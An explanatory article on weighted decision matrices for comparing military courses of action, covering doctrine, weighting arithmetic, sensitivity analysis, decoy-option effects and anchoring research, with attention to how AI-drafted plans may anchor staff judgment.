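# Weighted decision matrices and structured comparison of military courses of action as a check on anchoring

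## What does a military staff do when it compares courses of action?

A course of action (COA) is one complete candidate plan for accomplishing a military mission. Armed forces in the United States and NATO teach the officers on a commander's staff to draft several COAs, compare them against common evaluation criteria, such as speed, simplicity or risk, and recommend one to the commander, who decides. The staff usually compares the plans in a decision matrix, a table in which each plan gets a score or rank on each criterion, and these are added up to give the plan's total. A matrix may also include weights, which are numbers that set how much each criterion counts.

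The procedure gives a large headquarters a way to divide up its work. Some who teach it also say it guards against bias by keeping a group from settling on the first decent idea. That second use matters more now that AI systems can draft a plan in seconds, because a staff may have a finished proposal before any officer has sketched an alternative. A matrix might then lead the staff to compare the proposal with real alternatives, or it might equally let them put numbers on a preference they already had. The outcome depends a good deal on who picks the criteria, when they pick them, and how different the other plans really are.

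### From the mission to the commander's decision

The U.S. Army calls its planning method the military decisionmaking process. Its field manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), or FM 6-0, divides the process into seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis and war-gaming, COA comparison, COA approval, and the production of orders. The Army has since moved the process to a planning manual, FM 5-0, whose release Stenson (2022) announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Joint headquarters, which command forces from more than one service, plan in nearly the same order. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is a primer for planners at that level, though joint and service doctrine remain the authority. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations*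 (2026) follows a similar sequence and explains what officers do at each step.

In mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, which tasks are essential and what forces are likely to be available. In the NATO version, this ends with a briefing at which the commander validates the analysis and settles on a short statement of who must do what, when, where and why. The commander then issues planning guidance, which lists the enemy actions to consider, describes in broad terms the plans the commander wants, and sets criteria for choosing among them. If time is very short, the commander can skip the comparison by directing the staff to develop a single course of action.

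The planning group next splits into teams to develop courses of action, starting from what the enemy might do and outlining tentative plans. NATO encourages originality at this stage because it values the least predictable plan that is workable. The staff tests each outline for viability and shows those that pass to the commander, who may reject some, add others or change parts of them before anyone works them up in detail. A good deal of selection therefore happens while the plans are still outlines, well before the formal comparison.

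During analysis, the staff works out which forces act in each phase of each surviving plan, whether they can arrive in time, and how supply and communications hold up. The staff then wargames the courses of action (COAs), talking through or simulating one plan at a time, turn by turn, against an opposing plan. Ideally, it plays every plan against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action. NATO cautions that wargaming results "do not validate or invalidate a COA" and that staffs should treat them as data points about risk and opportunity.

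To compare courses of action, the NATO planning group first collects the advantages and disadvantages found in analysis and wargaming. It compares how well each plan meets the commander's criteria, rates how each performed against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves, and updates the risk assessment. It then recommends the plan with the highest probability of success within the risk and cost that the commander will accept.

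The commander usually decides at a briefing, and can accept a plan, accept it with changes, merge two or more, or tell the staff to develop a new one. The commander considers the staff's recommendation along with their own estimate, experience and judgment, and is not bound by the totals in a matrix.

Headquarters do not always carry out the full comparison. Marine Corps University's *6-7 COA C&D Process*, a page of the service's online planning course, notes that at lower levels of command the comparison may be an informal talk between the commander and a few staff members about how the wargame went. The Army has also complained about quality. Its lessons-learned handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, aims to reverse negative trends that observers saw in training exercises, and reminds staffs that planning is more than ticking boxes.

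### Tests a plan must pass, and criteria that rank the plans that pass

A military staff judges courses of action against two kinds of standard, which newcomers easily confuse. According to Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*, a plan has to meet both before a commander adopts it.

The first set consists of pass-or-fail screening tests. A plan must be suitable (it accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's guidance), feasible (the time, space and resources allow it), acceptable (the likely gain is worth the casualties and other losses), distinguishable (it differs enough from the other plans) and complete (it answers who, what, when, where, why and, roughly, how). NATO uses nearly the same five, with "exclusivity" in place of distinguishability and a check for compliance with doctrine under completeness. If a plan fails any test, the staff revises or drops it before the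 commander sees it.

Evaluation criteria rank the plans that have already passed screening, and they vary with the mission and the commander. The Marine Corps course lists many, including speed, risk, logistics, political considerations and the principles of war. A river crossing with too few boats fails on feasibility, however fast it would be. If two crossings both have enough boats, the staff may choose between them on speed.

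Distinguishability is the only one of the five tests that can't be judged from a single plan. It also seems to be the test that staffs most often meet only on paper. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) draws on his experience teaching the Army process to describe staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)". A throwaway is a weak plan that the staff adds to reach the required number and doesn't intend to choose. A staff that works this way can complete every later step, including the matrix, without comparing serious alternatives.

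Brender argues that developing three plans is useful even though two will be rejected. A rejected plan that could have worked can serve as a branch plan if circumstances change, or as a deception plan, since an enemy will find it believable. To produce plans that differ, he suggests listing the main risks first and writing down more than one general way to counter each. Enemy air defenses, for example, might be countered by artillery suppression or by a deception that draws their attention elsewhere, and each counter leads to its own plan. Brender relies on his experience as a teacher and does not count how many staffs behave this way, but his complaint is specific and comes from inside the institution.

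### Who sets the criteria and weights, and when

If officers choose the criteria before they know the plans, they can't easily choose them to suit a plan. In the Army's general problem-solving sequence, as given in a 2014 U.S. Army manual, the step "develop criteria" came before "generate possible solutions". NATO doctrine also has the commander set selection criteria in the planning guidance, ahead of COA development. However, the commander may modify the criteria when the staff shows its tentative plans, and the staff should review and discuss them then. This is reasonable because drafting plans teaches people more about the problem, but it means the final criteria can come from someone who has already seen the candidates.

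In the Marine Corps University course page *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander specifies the criteria later still, at the end of COA development, when the plans exist in draft but the wargame has not begun. The page's fictional commander bases them on knowledge, experience and judgment, and names tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations, enemy centers of gravity and friendly casualties. According to Marine Corps University's *6-18 Functional Eval*, a staff section such as logistics may also develop criteria in its own area and carry out its own evaluation. People who know the subject then do the scoring, but they also choose the criteria they score against.

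Doctrine gives less guidance on weights. NATO asks staffs to use the same criteria and weights for every plan. This rules out judging one plan mainly on speed and its rival mainly on safety, but it would not stop a staff from changing the weights for all plans at once after seeing the totals. Brender has planners list and weight their criteria after wargaming. He sets in advance only that a risk to the mission always outweighs a risk to the force, and leaves the size of the difference "completely at the planner's discretion".

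Staffs can easily get weights wrong, even in good faith. The April 2016 revision of the U.S. Army manual "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria", according to its change notice. Giving the least important criterion a heavy weight can lead a staff to recommend the worse plan, according to an article in Army Chemical Review, a professional bulletin.

### The matrices, and a claim about bias

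Staffs use several kinds of table. NATO lists free text, one-word descriptors, numerical ratings and rank orders or plus and minus signs, and leaves the choice to the commander's preference. In outline they work like this:

| Type | What the staff writes in each cell | How a favorite emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted numerical | A score or rank, multiplied by the criterion's weight | The cells add up to a total for each plan |
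| Simple ranking | The plan's place on that criterion: first, second, third | The places add up, and the lowest total wins |
| Plus/minus | A plus, a zero or a minus | The reader looks at the balance of signs |
| Descriptive | A comment, or a word such as good, medium or bad | The reader weighs the comments; there is no total |

The same plans can look rather different in a descriptive table and a simple ranking. The table might record that one plan is "an hour faster, but only if the northern road stays open". The ranking would reduce that comment to a 1 and a 2, leaving out the condition about the road and any sign of whether an hour matters.

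The Marine Corps University course treats some formats as more subjective than others. Its *6-17 Narrative Comp* calls the descriptive version "the most subjective of the evaluation tools" and says that it reflects the preferences of a person or group. The course makes a much stronger claim about simple ranking, which *6-16 Rank Comparison* says "minimizes perceptual bias and intuitive insight".

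This claim has some merit. An officer who has to rank each plan on each criterion can't rely only on a general preference for one, and colleagues can challenge a specific ranking more easily than an overall impression. But the officers who hold that preference also assign the rankings. If they favor a plan, nothing in the format prevents them from ranking it first on simplicity, which can't be measured objectively. The claim is empirical and could be true for some biases and false for others, but the page cites no experiment to support it. Oddly, the page also treats "intuitive insight" as something to eliminate, although NATO expects the commander to decide partly on experience and judgment.

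### Anchoring

When a plan arrives early, the bias that matters most is anchoring, which pulls later judgments toward the first proposal or number. In the simplest case, people who hear a high number before estimating a quantity tend to give higher estimates than people who hear a low one, even when the number is irrelevant. A plan is a larger and more complex anchor than a number because it includes assumptions, a vocabulary and a way of dividing up the problem.

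Suppose a brigade has orders to cross a river before dawn. The staff gives the order to a language model, which within a minute drafts a plan to cross at the northern bridge under smoke, with a timeline, a sketch and a task for every battalion. The officers start on alternatives only after reading this draft, with four hours left. Their second plan is the same operation at the southern bridge, and their third is a ferry crossing that nobody believes in. When someone asks for criteria, they think of speed first, perhaps because the draft has such a detailed timeline. Nobody asks whether the far bank will bear the weight of tanks, because all three plans rest on the draft's assumption that it will. Although no one has cheated, the final matrix may look just like one from a staff that started without a draft.

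An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and strategy, argues that an officer in a headquarters who reviews a polished AI recommendation at machine speed faces a different mental task from one who built the recommendation from scratch. It also argues that a weak assumption can be harder to spot when the output is more coherent. This concern is about trust in finished work, which is close to anchoring but distinct from it, because an officer could thoroughly distrust the draft and still think only of variations on it.

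### Where AI-made plans now come in

War on the Rocks reports that in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, an AI system took less than a minute to build courses of action that evaluators rated 97 percent viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The article cautions that the trial lasted only two weeks and used a single vendor's tool, and that the vendor had cleaned and normalized the data and translated the narrative material beforehand. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced people still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

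The rating also measured something narrower than the quality of a plan. "Viable" meant roughly that the plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the makeup of the force, which in doctrinal terms is a screening test, mostly for feasibility. A machine that produces ten feasible plans in a minute is useful, but a commander can't use the 97 percent figure to choose among them or to judge whether they differ in any way that matters.

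The Army has its own experimental system, COA-GPT, which the Army Research Laboratory took to the Project Convergence Capstone 6 exercise at Fort Irwin, California, on July 17–29, 2026. According to an Army account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. Leaders can convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap components to test new capabilities. The program manager, Amar Marathe, says that it lets soldiers "generate and compare" options, so one tool would draft plans and do at least part of the comparison. The account gives no results on the quality of the plans. It lists how generative AI affects the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs among the questions for future work.

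Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project that Scale AI works on, is more ambitious on paper. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for the company, describes software agents that will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and "validate" courses of action. Most of this description is in the future tense, and it comes from the vendor. The word "validate" also seems to conflict with NATO's position that wargames do not validate courses of action. Thousands of simulations can show how a plan fares under the model's assumptions, but if they all share a wrong assumption, their results can agree closely and still be wrong.

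Staff officers can also get an early draft without a specialized planner. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its GenAI.mil platform in August 2026 for document-heavy planning and logistics work, and that a system called Agent Network, launched in June, turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds. This speed can upset the order of the planning steps. In NATO's sequence, the commander's first set of criteria comes before the first plan, which was natural when plans took hours or days to write. A staff with one of these tools can have a complete draft while mission analysis is still under way, and the people who then propose the criteria will already have read it.

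## How does a decision matrix reach its ranking, and how easily does the ranking change?

Officers who propose criteria after reading a draft plan can sway the result only as far as the arithmetic of the matrix allows. That arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. In the U.S. Army's version, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight. Each plan's total is then:

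total = sum of (weight × rank) over all the criteria

This total is a rank sum, and the plan with the lowest one wins.

### The Army's sample matrix

The April 2016 revision of the U.S. Army manual FM 6-0 includes a sample matrix that compares two plans on five criteria. The criteria include fires (artillery and other strikes that support the troops), civil control (keeping order among the population), and mass (concentrating combat power at the decisive point). The chief of staff or executive officer estimates the weights during mission analysis, and the commander then adjusts or approves them. The numbers in brackets are ranks after weighting.

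| | Simplicity | Maneuver | Fires | Civil control | Mass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| COA 1 | 2 | 2 (4) | 2 | 1 | 1 (2) | 8 (11) |
| COA 2 | 1 | 1 (2) | 1 | 2 | 2 (4) | 7 (10) |

COA 2 wins by 10 to 11 with weights and by 7 to 8 without them. Under the manual's procedure, the staff records both totals, which lets readers see whether the weights changed the winner.

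COA 2 is one place ahead on simplicity, maneuver and fires, and one place behind on civil control and mass. Each criterion therefore changes the gap between the totals by its own weight, so COA 2 wins only if the first three weights add up to more than the last two. In the sample, the sums are 4 and 3, so COA 2 wins by one point.

A small change in weighting can erase that one-point lead. If the commander raises the weight on mass from 2 to 3, the plans tie at 12. At 4, COA 1 wins with the lower total, 13 to 14. The staff could also split mass into two criteria, such as concentration of troops and concentration of firepower, and give each a weight of 2. If COA 1 ranks first on both, this has the same effect as raising the weight on mass to 4. An officer who checked only for increased weights would miss the change.

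Changing a rank can affect the result more than changing a weight. If the staff decides that COA 1 is the simpler plan after all, the two ranks for simplicity swap and COA 1 wins 10 to 11, even though simplicity has one of the lowest weights in the table. Swapping two ranks moves the gap between the totals by twice the criterion's weight, whereas moving the weight on mass by one step only produced a tie. The manual acknowledges that the process may rest on "highly subjective judgments" that change dramatically during the evaluation. It also says that comparing the plans on each criterion is probably more useful than comparing their totals.

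### Trying every set of weights

Trying every combination of weights can show how much the result depends on them. If each of the five weights can be 1, 2 or 3, there are 243 combinations. With the manual's ranks unchanged, COA 2 wins under 192 of them, COA 1 wins under 21, and the plans tie under the other 30.

Reporting the whole count is a form of sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing the ranking under other weights or scores to see whether the winner changes. Picking one of the 21 sets that favor COA 1 and presenting it as the staff's considered priorities would be weight tuning, which means choosing or changing weights or criteria so that an already favored option wins. The arithmetic on the briefing slide would be correct either way. An officer who wanted COA 1 could find a suitable set by hand in a few minutes, and a language model could list all 21 almost at once.

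The count can mislead too, because it treats every set of weights as equally reasonable. If a commander has said firmly that mass matters most, only 17 of the 243 sets fit, because only those give mass a higher weight than every other criterion. Each COA wins under five of those sets and seven are ties, so COA 2 loses its comfortable lead. The count also depends on the range of weights allowed. If each weight can only be 1 or 2, COA 1 wins under one set in 32. If the weights can fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely, it wins 22.5 percent of the time. A staff that reports such a count should therefore also report which weights it allowed, and why.

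A second approach is to find the weight at which the winner changes. *From DECMAT to SquidMat*, an undated account by a former instructor at CAS³, an Army staff school, describes how he built this into a teaching program. The school's earlier software, DECMAT, moved each weight up and down by three and checked whether the answer changed. His replacement, SquidMat, calculates every weight at which two plans tie, and reports which plan wins just beyond that point. Applied to the Army's sample, with the other four weights left alone, the method gives these results:

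| Criterion | Weight in the sample | Weight at which the plans tie | Where COA 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1 | None above zero | Nowhere |
| Maneuver | 2 | 1 | Below 1 |
| Fires | 1 | None above zero | Nowhere |
| Civil control | 1 | 2 | Above 2 |
| Mass | 2 | 3 | Above 3 |

A commander can use this table more easily than a count of 243 cases because it narrows the argument to three questions. Nobody needs to debate the weight on fires, but people may well disagree about whether civil control deserves more than twice the weight of simplicity, and the table shows that the ranking depends on their answer. The method misses combined changes. Lowering the weight on maneuver to 1 produces only a tie, as does raising the weight on civil control to 2, but doing both puts COA 1 first.

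Changing the weights cannot make a plan win if one rival ranks above it on every criterion, even if the plan beats all the others. As long as the weights are positive, that rival will always have a lower, and so better, total.

Some reasonable plans can't win either, whatever the weights. Suppose a matrix ranks three plans on speed and safety. One plan is first for speed and last for safety, another is the reverse, and the third is second on both. A commander might sensibly prefer the third plan because it has no serious weakness. But it beats the fast plan only if safety has the higher weight, and it beats the safe plan only if speed does, so its best possible result is a three-way tie when the weights are equal.

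### Weights that point the wrong way or count for too much

People can also accidentally give the most important criterion a small weight when it needs a large one. A weight multiplies the difference between first and second place, so it sets the penalty for doing badly on that criterion. Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in Army Chemical Review, explains that a small weight can seem natural because low totals win and a small weight keeps the criterion's numbers small.

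His example has two plans and two criteria. COA A is first on the more important criterion and second on the other, and COA B is the reverse. Without weights they tie at 3. Doubling the weight on the important criterion gives A the win, by 4 to 5, while doubling the weight on the other gives it to B, also by 4 to 5. (The published table misprints B's rank on the important criterion as 1. Its printed total of 5 works only if the rank is 2.)

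Schropfer cited the 2014 edition of FM 6-0. The change notice for the 2016 revision doesn't describe the weighting errors that the Army corrected, but the revised sample matrix includes a note that higher weights mean more important criteria, which would clear up this confusion.

A weight can also be so large that one criterion decides the ranking. Schropfer assigns weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1 to four criteria. COA A ranks first on the heaviest criterion and second on the other three, and COA B is the reverse. The lower total wins, but both total 18, and he assumes the staff will break the tie in favor of A because it is better on the most important criterion. If the top weight drops to 5, B wins with 16 to A's 17. He concludes that the highest weight should be at least 1 less than the sum of the others.

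Schropfer adds that staffs run into this problem most often when they use three criteria or fewer, and that weighting any one of three breaks his rule. That is true if the staff raises only one weight, since with weights of 2, 1 and 1 the heaviest equals the other two combined. Weights of 2, 2 and 1 satisfy the rule but don't change which of two plans wins. Any two of those criteria outweigh the third, so the plan that leads on two criteria wins, as it would with equal weights. With two plans and three criteria, weights can leave the result unchanged, produce a tie, or let a single criterion decide it.

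One criterion can also decide the ranking alone when the weights look moderate. *From DECMAT to SquidMat* warns that students set weights too far apart. For example, rating each of four criteria four times as important as the next gives weights of 64, 16, 4 and 1. The paper limits each step to a factor of two, which gives 8, 4, 2 and 1, and calls that "a decent spread". But 8 is still more than 4, 2 and 1 combined, so when two plans are ranked against each other on every criterion, the plan that ranks better on the first one wins.

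DECMAT derived its weights from judgments about which of two criteria mattered more, and by how much. It entered "slightly more important" as a 2, although most people would not take "slightly more" to mean "twice as much". Students who had to explain their weights learned to call them "eigenvalues derived from the pairwise comparison matrix". According to *From DECMAT to SquidMat*, neither the students nor the instructors understood this answer.

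It can be reasonable for one criterion to decide the ranking. A commander may believe that no gain in speed or any other criterion could make up for more casualties. It would then be clearer to say so and choose the plan with the fewest expected casualties than to fill in three more columns that can't affect the result.

Schropfer's rule also holds only for two plans. Under his corrected weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, B wins with a total of 16 to A's 17. Adding a third plan that ranks second on the heaviest criterion and last on the other three pushes B down to third on the heaviest criterion and raises its total to 21. A then wins with its total unchanged, although the new plan finishes far behind at 28.

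### How a throwaway option can change the winner

If the plans are compared by rank sum, including even one of the throwaway plans that Brender complains about can change which serious plan wins.

In a simple case, a staff ranks two plans on five equally weighted criteria and adds up the ranks, with the lowest total winning. Plan A is first on three criteria and second on two, so it beats plan B by 7 to 8. The staff then adds plan C, which is third on the three criteria that A leads and second on the two that B leads, moving A down to third on those two. A's total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, so B now ranks first.

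| | Three criteria where A leads | Two criteria where B leads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 9 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 8 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 13 |

B now wins by 8 to 9 because C has pushed A down a place on the two criteria where A was already behind. The weights and the information about A and B have not changed, and A is still better than B on three of the five criteria.

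C is also worse than B on every criterion, so it is in effect a weaker copy of B. A staff that favors one plan and adds a poorer version of it to the list could therefore help its favorite unintentionally. This could easily happen if the staff starts from an AI-generated draft and the second and third plans are variations on the first. The copy helps only if it ranks between the two serious plans on some criterion where the favorite leads.

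Adding a third plan can also reverse the ranking in the Army's sample matrix. If the new plan ranks last on simplicity, maneuver and fires, and second on civil control and mass, it totals 18 under the manual's weights. COA 1 stays at 11, but COA 2 rises from 10 to 13, so COA 1 now has the lowest total and wins.

Voting theorists call the equal-weight rank sum the Borda count. In a Canadian staff-college paper, *DND and Multi-Criteria Decision Making Methods (MCDMM)*, Desjardins (2015) recommends that Canada's Department of National Defence use it along with the Condorcet method, which compares options two at a time. The two methods disagree about the example above. A beats B on three of the five criteria and beats C on three, so A is the Condorcet winner with or without C on the list. But pairwise results can go in a circle, as when Oklahoma beats Texas, Texas beats Texas Tech, and Texas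 Tech beats Oklahoma in college football. A matrix with three plans can produce the same pattern, and the pairwise comparisons then give no winner.

A staff can easily guard against the throwaway effect by deleting the weakest plan, ranking the remaining plans again on each criterion, and adding up the new ranks. If the order of the remaining plans changes, the commander should know before approving one.

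### Ranks, sizes and fixed standards

A throwaway plan can change the ranking because each plan's rank depends on which other plans are on the list. Ranks also omit the size of the gaps between plans, so an hour saved counts the same as a minute saved.

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) objects that its own low-score method can count one gallon of fuel as much as one casualty when "fuel used" and "casualties" are both criteria. It offers a relative value method as an alternative. The staff gives the best plan on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, places the others in proportion between them, and adds up the points. The plan with the highest total ranks first.

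This method keeps some information about the size of the gaps when there are three or more plans, but none when there are only two, because one plan always gets 100 and the other 0. A plan that saves one gallon of fuel would gain as many points as a plan that saves thirty lives, which is the distortion the guide was meant to avoid. SquidMat has the same limitation because it converts each figure into a Z score (the distance from the average divided by the typical spread), and with two plans those scores are always equal and opposite, however large the gap.

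Under both methods, adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change how the other plans rank. Suppose that plan A crosses a river in 4 hours with 30 expected casualties, and plan B takes 6 hours with 20. On the 0–100 scale, with equal weights, each plan gets 100 points on one criterion and 0 on the other, so they tie. The staff then adds a plan that takes 14 hours with 25 casualties. The speed scale now runs from 4 to 14 hours, so B gets 80 points for speed and wins by 180 to 100. If the extra plan instead takes 5 hours with 70 casualties, the casualty scale runs from 20 to 70, so A gets 80 points for casualties and wins by 180 to 100.

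Scoring each plan against a fixed standard avoids this. Before seeing any plans, the commander might decide that a crossing earns 100 points if it takes no time and none if it takes 12 hours. A 4-hour crossing then earns about 67 points regardless of the other plans. FM 6-0 describes comparison as a process that evaluates plans "independently and against set evaluation criteria", and a fixed scale fits that description better than the ranks in the manual's sample.

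A fixed scale still depends on somebody's judgment. If it runs to 12 hours, each hour saved is worth about 8 points, and if it runs to 24, each hour is worth about 4. Whoever sets the ends of the scale therefore partly sets the weights, and could tune them that way too. Some criteria also have no natural unit. For these, *From DECMAT to SquidMat* suggests rating the plans from 1 to 10 rather than ranking them. The ratings are rough, but unlike ranks, they can show that two plans are nearly equal.

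The most useful feature of the Army's 2020 guide may be that its example matrix puts each plan's raw data in a column next to its score. The Army also asks staffs to remind the commander of the raw figures and of what each criterion means. A commander who can see "4 hours, 30 casualties" beside "6 hours, 20 casualties" can weigh them directly, without relying on how the staff turned them into points.

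### When the weights hardly matter

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes a well-known argument that people worry too much about weights. It examines formulas that predict an outcome, such as a student's grades, by adding up several pieces of information. Statisticians normally calculate the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) tried cruder methods. They gave every piece of information the same weight, and they also generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, fixing only whether each item should count for or against. They then compared the formulas' predictions with those of human judges.

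The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with the true outcomes, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the study predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
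| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies, and random weights did at least as well as the judges. The best possible weights look better still, but they were fitted to the same cases they predict. Equal weights did better in three of the four studies that calculated weights on some cases and tested them on others. The exception was the study of psychiatric diagnoses, where fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. Fitted weights need around 15 or 20 cases for each piece of information to be reliable, and no headquarters has nearly that many comparable battles.

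Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did. This supports using a matrix, in which officers judge one criterion at a time and then combine the scores arithmetically. It also suggests that a staff should spend more time choosing the criteria than arguing over whether one deserves a weight of 2 or 3.

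Dawes notes, however, that different weights give similar totals only as long as the criteria are not negatively correlated, meaning that a high score on one doesn't tend to go with a low score on another. Military plans often fail to meet this condition. In Dawes's example, two people score the same options on two criteria, X and Y, which use the same scale. If one person counts X double and the other counts Y double, their totals still correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated.

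His example can be extended to cases where X and Y are correlated. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the two sets of totals is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). When r is 0.5, so that options good at one thing tend to be good at the other, the totals correlate at about 0.93, and it hardly matters whose weights the staff uses. When r is −0.5, the correlation between the totals falls to 0.50. When r is −0.8, it is zero, meaning the two people's totals have no linear relationship.

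Scores on different criteria are probably negatively correlated across courses of action. A plan that is worse than a rival on everything should have no serious supporters, so the plans left for the final comparison mostly gain on one criterion by giving something up on another. For example, a faster crossing means losing more lives. In the Army's sample, every criterion favors one plan over the other, and changing a single weight by two points reverses the result.

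Dawes was also predicting outcomes across many cases, whereas a commander picks one plan from two or three. A formula can put a hundred applicants in roughly the right order and still rank the top two the wrong way round. Dawes argued that simple weights are useful even when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's eventual success in a profession, which is closer to a commander's position. But in those cases equal weights are a sensible default that remains unproven.

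His main example of equal weights in a real decision concerns the Denver police, who wanted a new bullet in 1974. The police and their critics had been arguing about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. They then had ballistics experts separately score each bullet on how well it stopped someone from shooting back, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones. The bullet with the highest score stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

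The new bullet was better than the old one on both counts, so no positive weights could have reversed that comparison. Weights did matter in choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat outright. According to Dawes, the scores for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so giving each the same weight as stopping power made avoiding harm count about twice as much as stopping power, just as splitting mass in two doubles its weight in the Army's matrix.

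## Does judging options criterion by criterion weaken an early favourite?

Dawes's case for simple arithmetic depends on sound numbers. In his biopsy example, the doctors recorded useful details and went wrong only when they combined them into an overall rating. A staff that has read a finished draft may go wrong earlier, when scoring each criterion. If an officer's score for the draft's supply plan depends partly on how much they like the whole draft, all five scores in a five-criterion matrix may partly reflect that overall opinion.

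Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in judgments of job candidates, restaurants, apartments and patients. Scoring one criterion at a time seems to work better than relying on an overall impression. It is much less effective against an existing favorite, because people tend to interpret each new fact in its favor.

### Why separate scores should help

The usual reason for scoring criteria separately is to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of other qualities. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, give the example of investors who see an impressive product demonstration and then rate the company's managers too highly. Similarly, a draft plan that is clear and well formatted might receive too high a rating for its logistics.

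They argue that people quickly form an overall picture of an option from little evidence, that this picture is more coherent than the facts justify, and that people are slow to revise it. A team choosing a factory site, for example, will tend to exaggerate the benefits of whichever site becomes the favorite and underestimate its costs. They expect this bias to be stronger in a group than in one person working alone.

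Their remedy is the mediating assessments protocol, which delays the overall verdict until people have rated each important aspect of the decision. For a company thinking of buying a competitor, it works roughly like this:

1. The team lists a handful of key aspects in advance, such as expected savings or the quality of the other firm's managers.
2. For each aspect, someone rates how strongly the evidence argues for or against the deal, using only the facts on that aspect and ignoring how much it matters overall.
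3. The board goes through the ratings one at a time and accepts or changes them. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole.
4. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal and votes.

The closest thing to a military test of this idea is Kahneman's account of assessing recruits in the Israeli army. While serving there in 1956, he found that interviewers' overall ratings poorly predicted how well recruits later did. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The plain average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Kahneman and colleagues add that dozens of later hiring studies found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones.

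This is good evidence for scoring before judging, and it fits Dawes's finding that equal weights do well. It's weaker evidence about early favorites. Interviewers usually haven't read a polished case for hiring a candidate before they meet, and the hiring studies compared structured interviews with unstructured ones, without testing whether separate scores can change an existing preference.

There is also little direct evidence for the protocol. One venture capital firm that adopted it reported that meetings saved time and that several decisions were better, but Kahneman and colleagues say the measurable effects will take years to assess. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes reducing noise (random differences between people's judgments) as a primary aim of the protocol, which Kahneman and Sibony devised with Lovallo.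 Averaging several officers' scores would reduce noise, since one officer's harshness offsets another's generosity, but it wouldn't remove a bias they all share from reading the same draft.

The protocol's inventors advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them as mechanical and partly because criteria can interact in ways that a sum misses. They would assess make-or-break aspects first and leave the rest to informed judgment. Their case therefore supports filling in the matrix's cells separately, but gives much less support to adding them up into a weighted total.

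### What an early leader does to later scores

Predecisional distortion is the tendency to interpret new evidence, without noticing, in favor of the option currently ahead. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave people a prior preference for one of two options and found that they interpreted new information in its favor. People who started with no preference did the same once one option began to pull ahead. Both effects were larger than the better-known tendency to view a choice more favorably after making it.

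Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, used a task closer to the way a staff fills in a matrix. They gave people fairly ambiguous information about two made-up brands, one attribute at a time. Participants judged each new attribute in favor of the brand they already thought was leading, even when nobody had asked them to choose. A staff that compares all the plans on one criterion after another is doing much the same thing, so the same bias could affect its scores. Telling the staff to delay its verdict may not help if officers privately pick a leader anyway.

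In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013) had 431 students choose between pairs of risky options, such as two gambles, two medical treatments or two light-rail plans that might win a mayoral candidate votes. The students saw five pieces of information about each pair, one at a time. The first strongly favored one option and the fourth strongly favored the other. The second and third leaned weakly in opposite directions, and the fifth was meant to be neutral.

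The researchers then swapped the first and fourth items for some of the students, so everyone saw the same facts but the early leader varied. After each item, students rated on a nine-point scale which option that item alone favored. A control group of 84 students rated the same items, but the option names changed every time so no option could build up a lead. The difference between the two groups' ratings measured the distortion.

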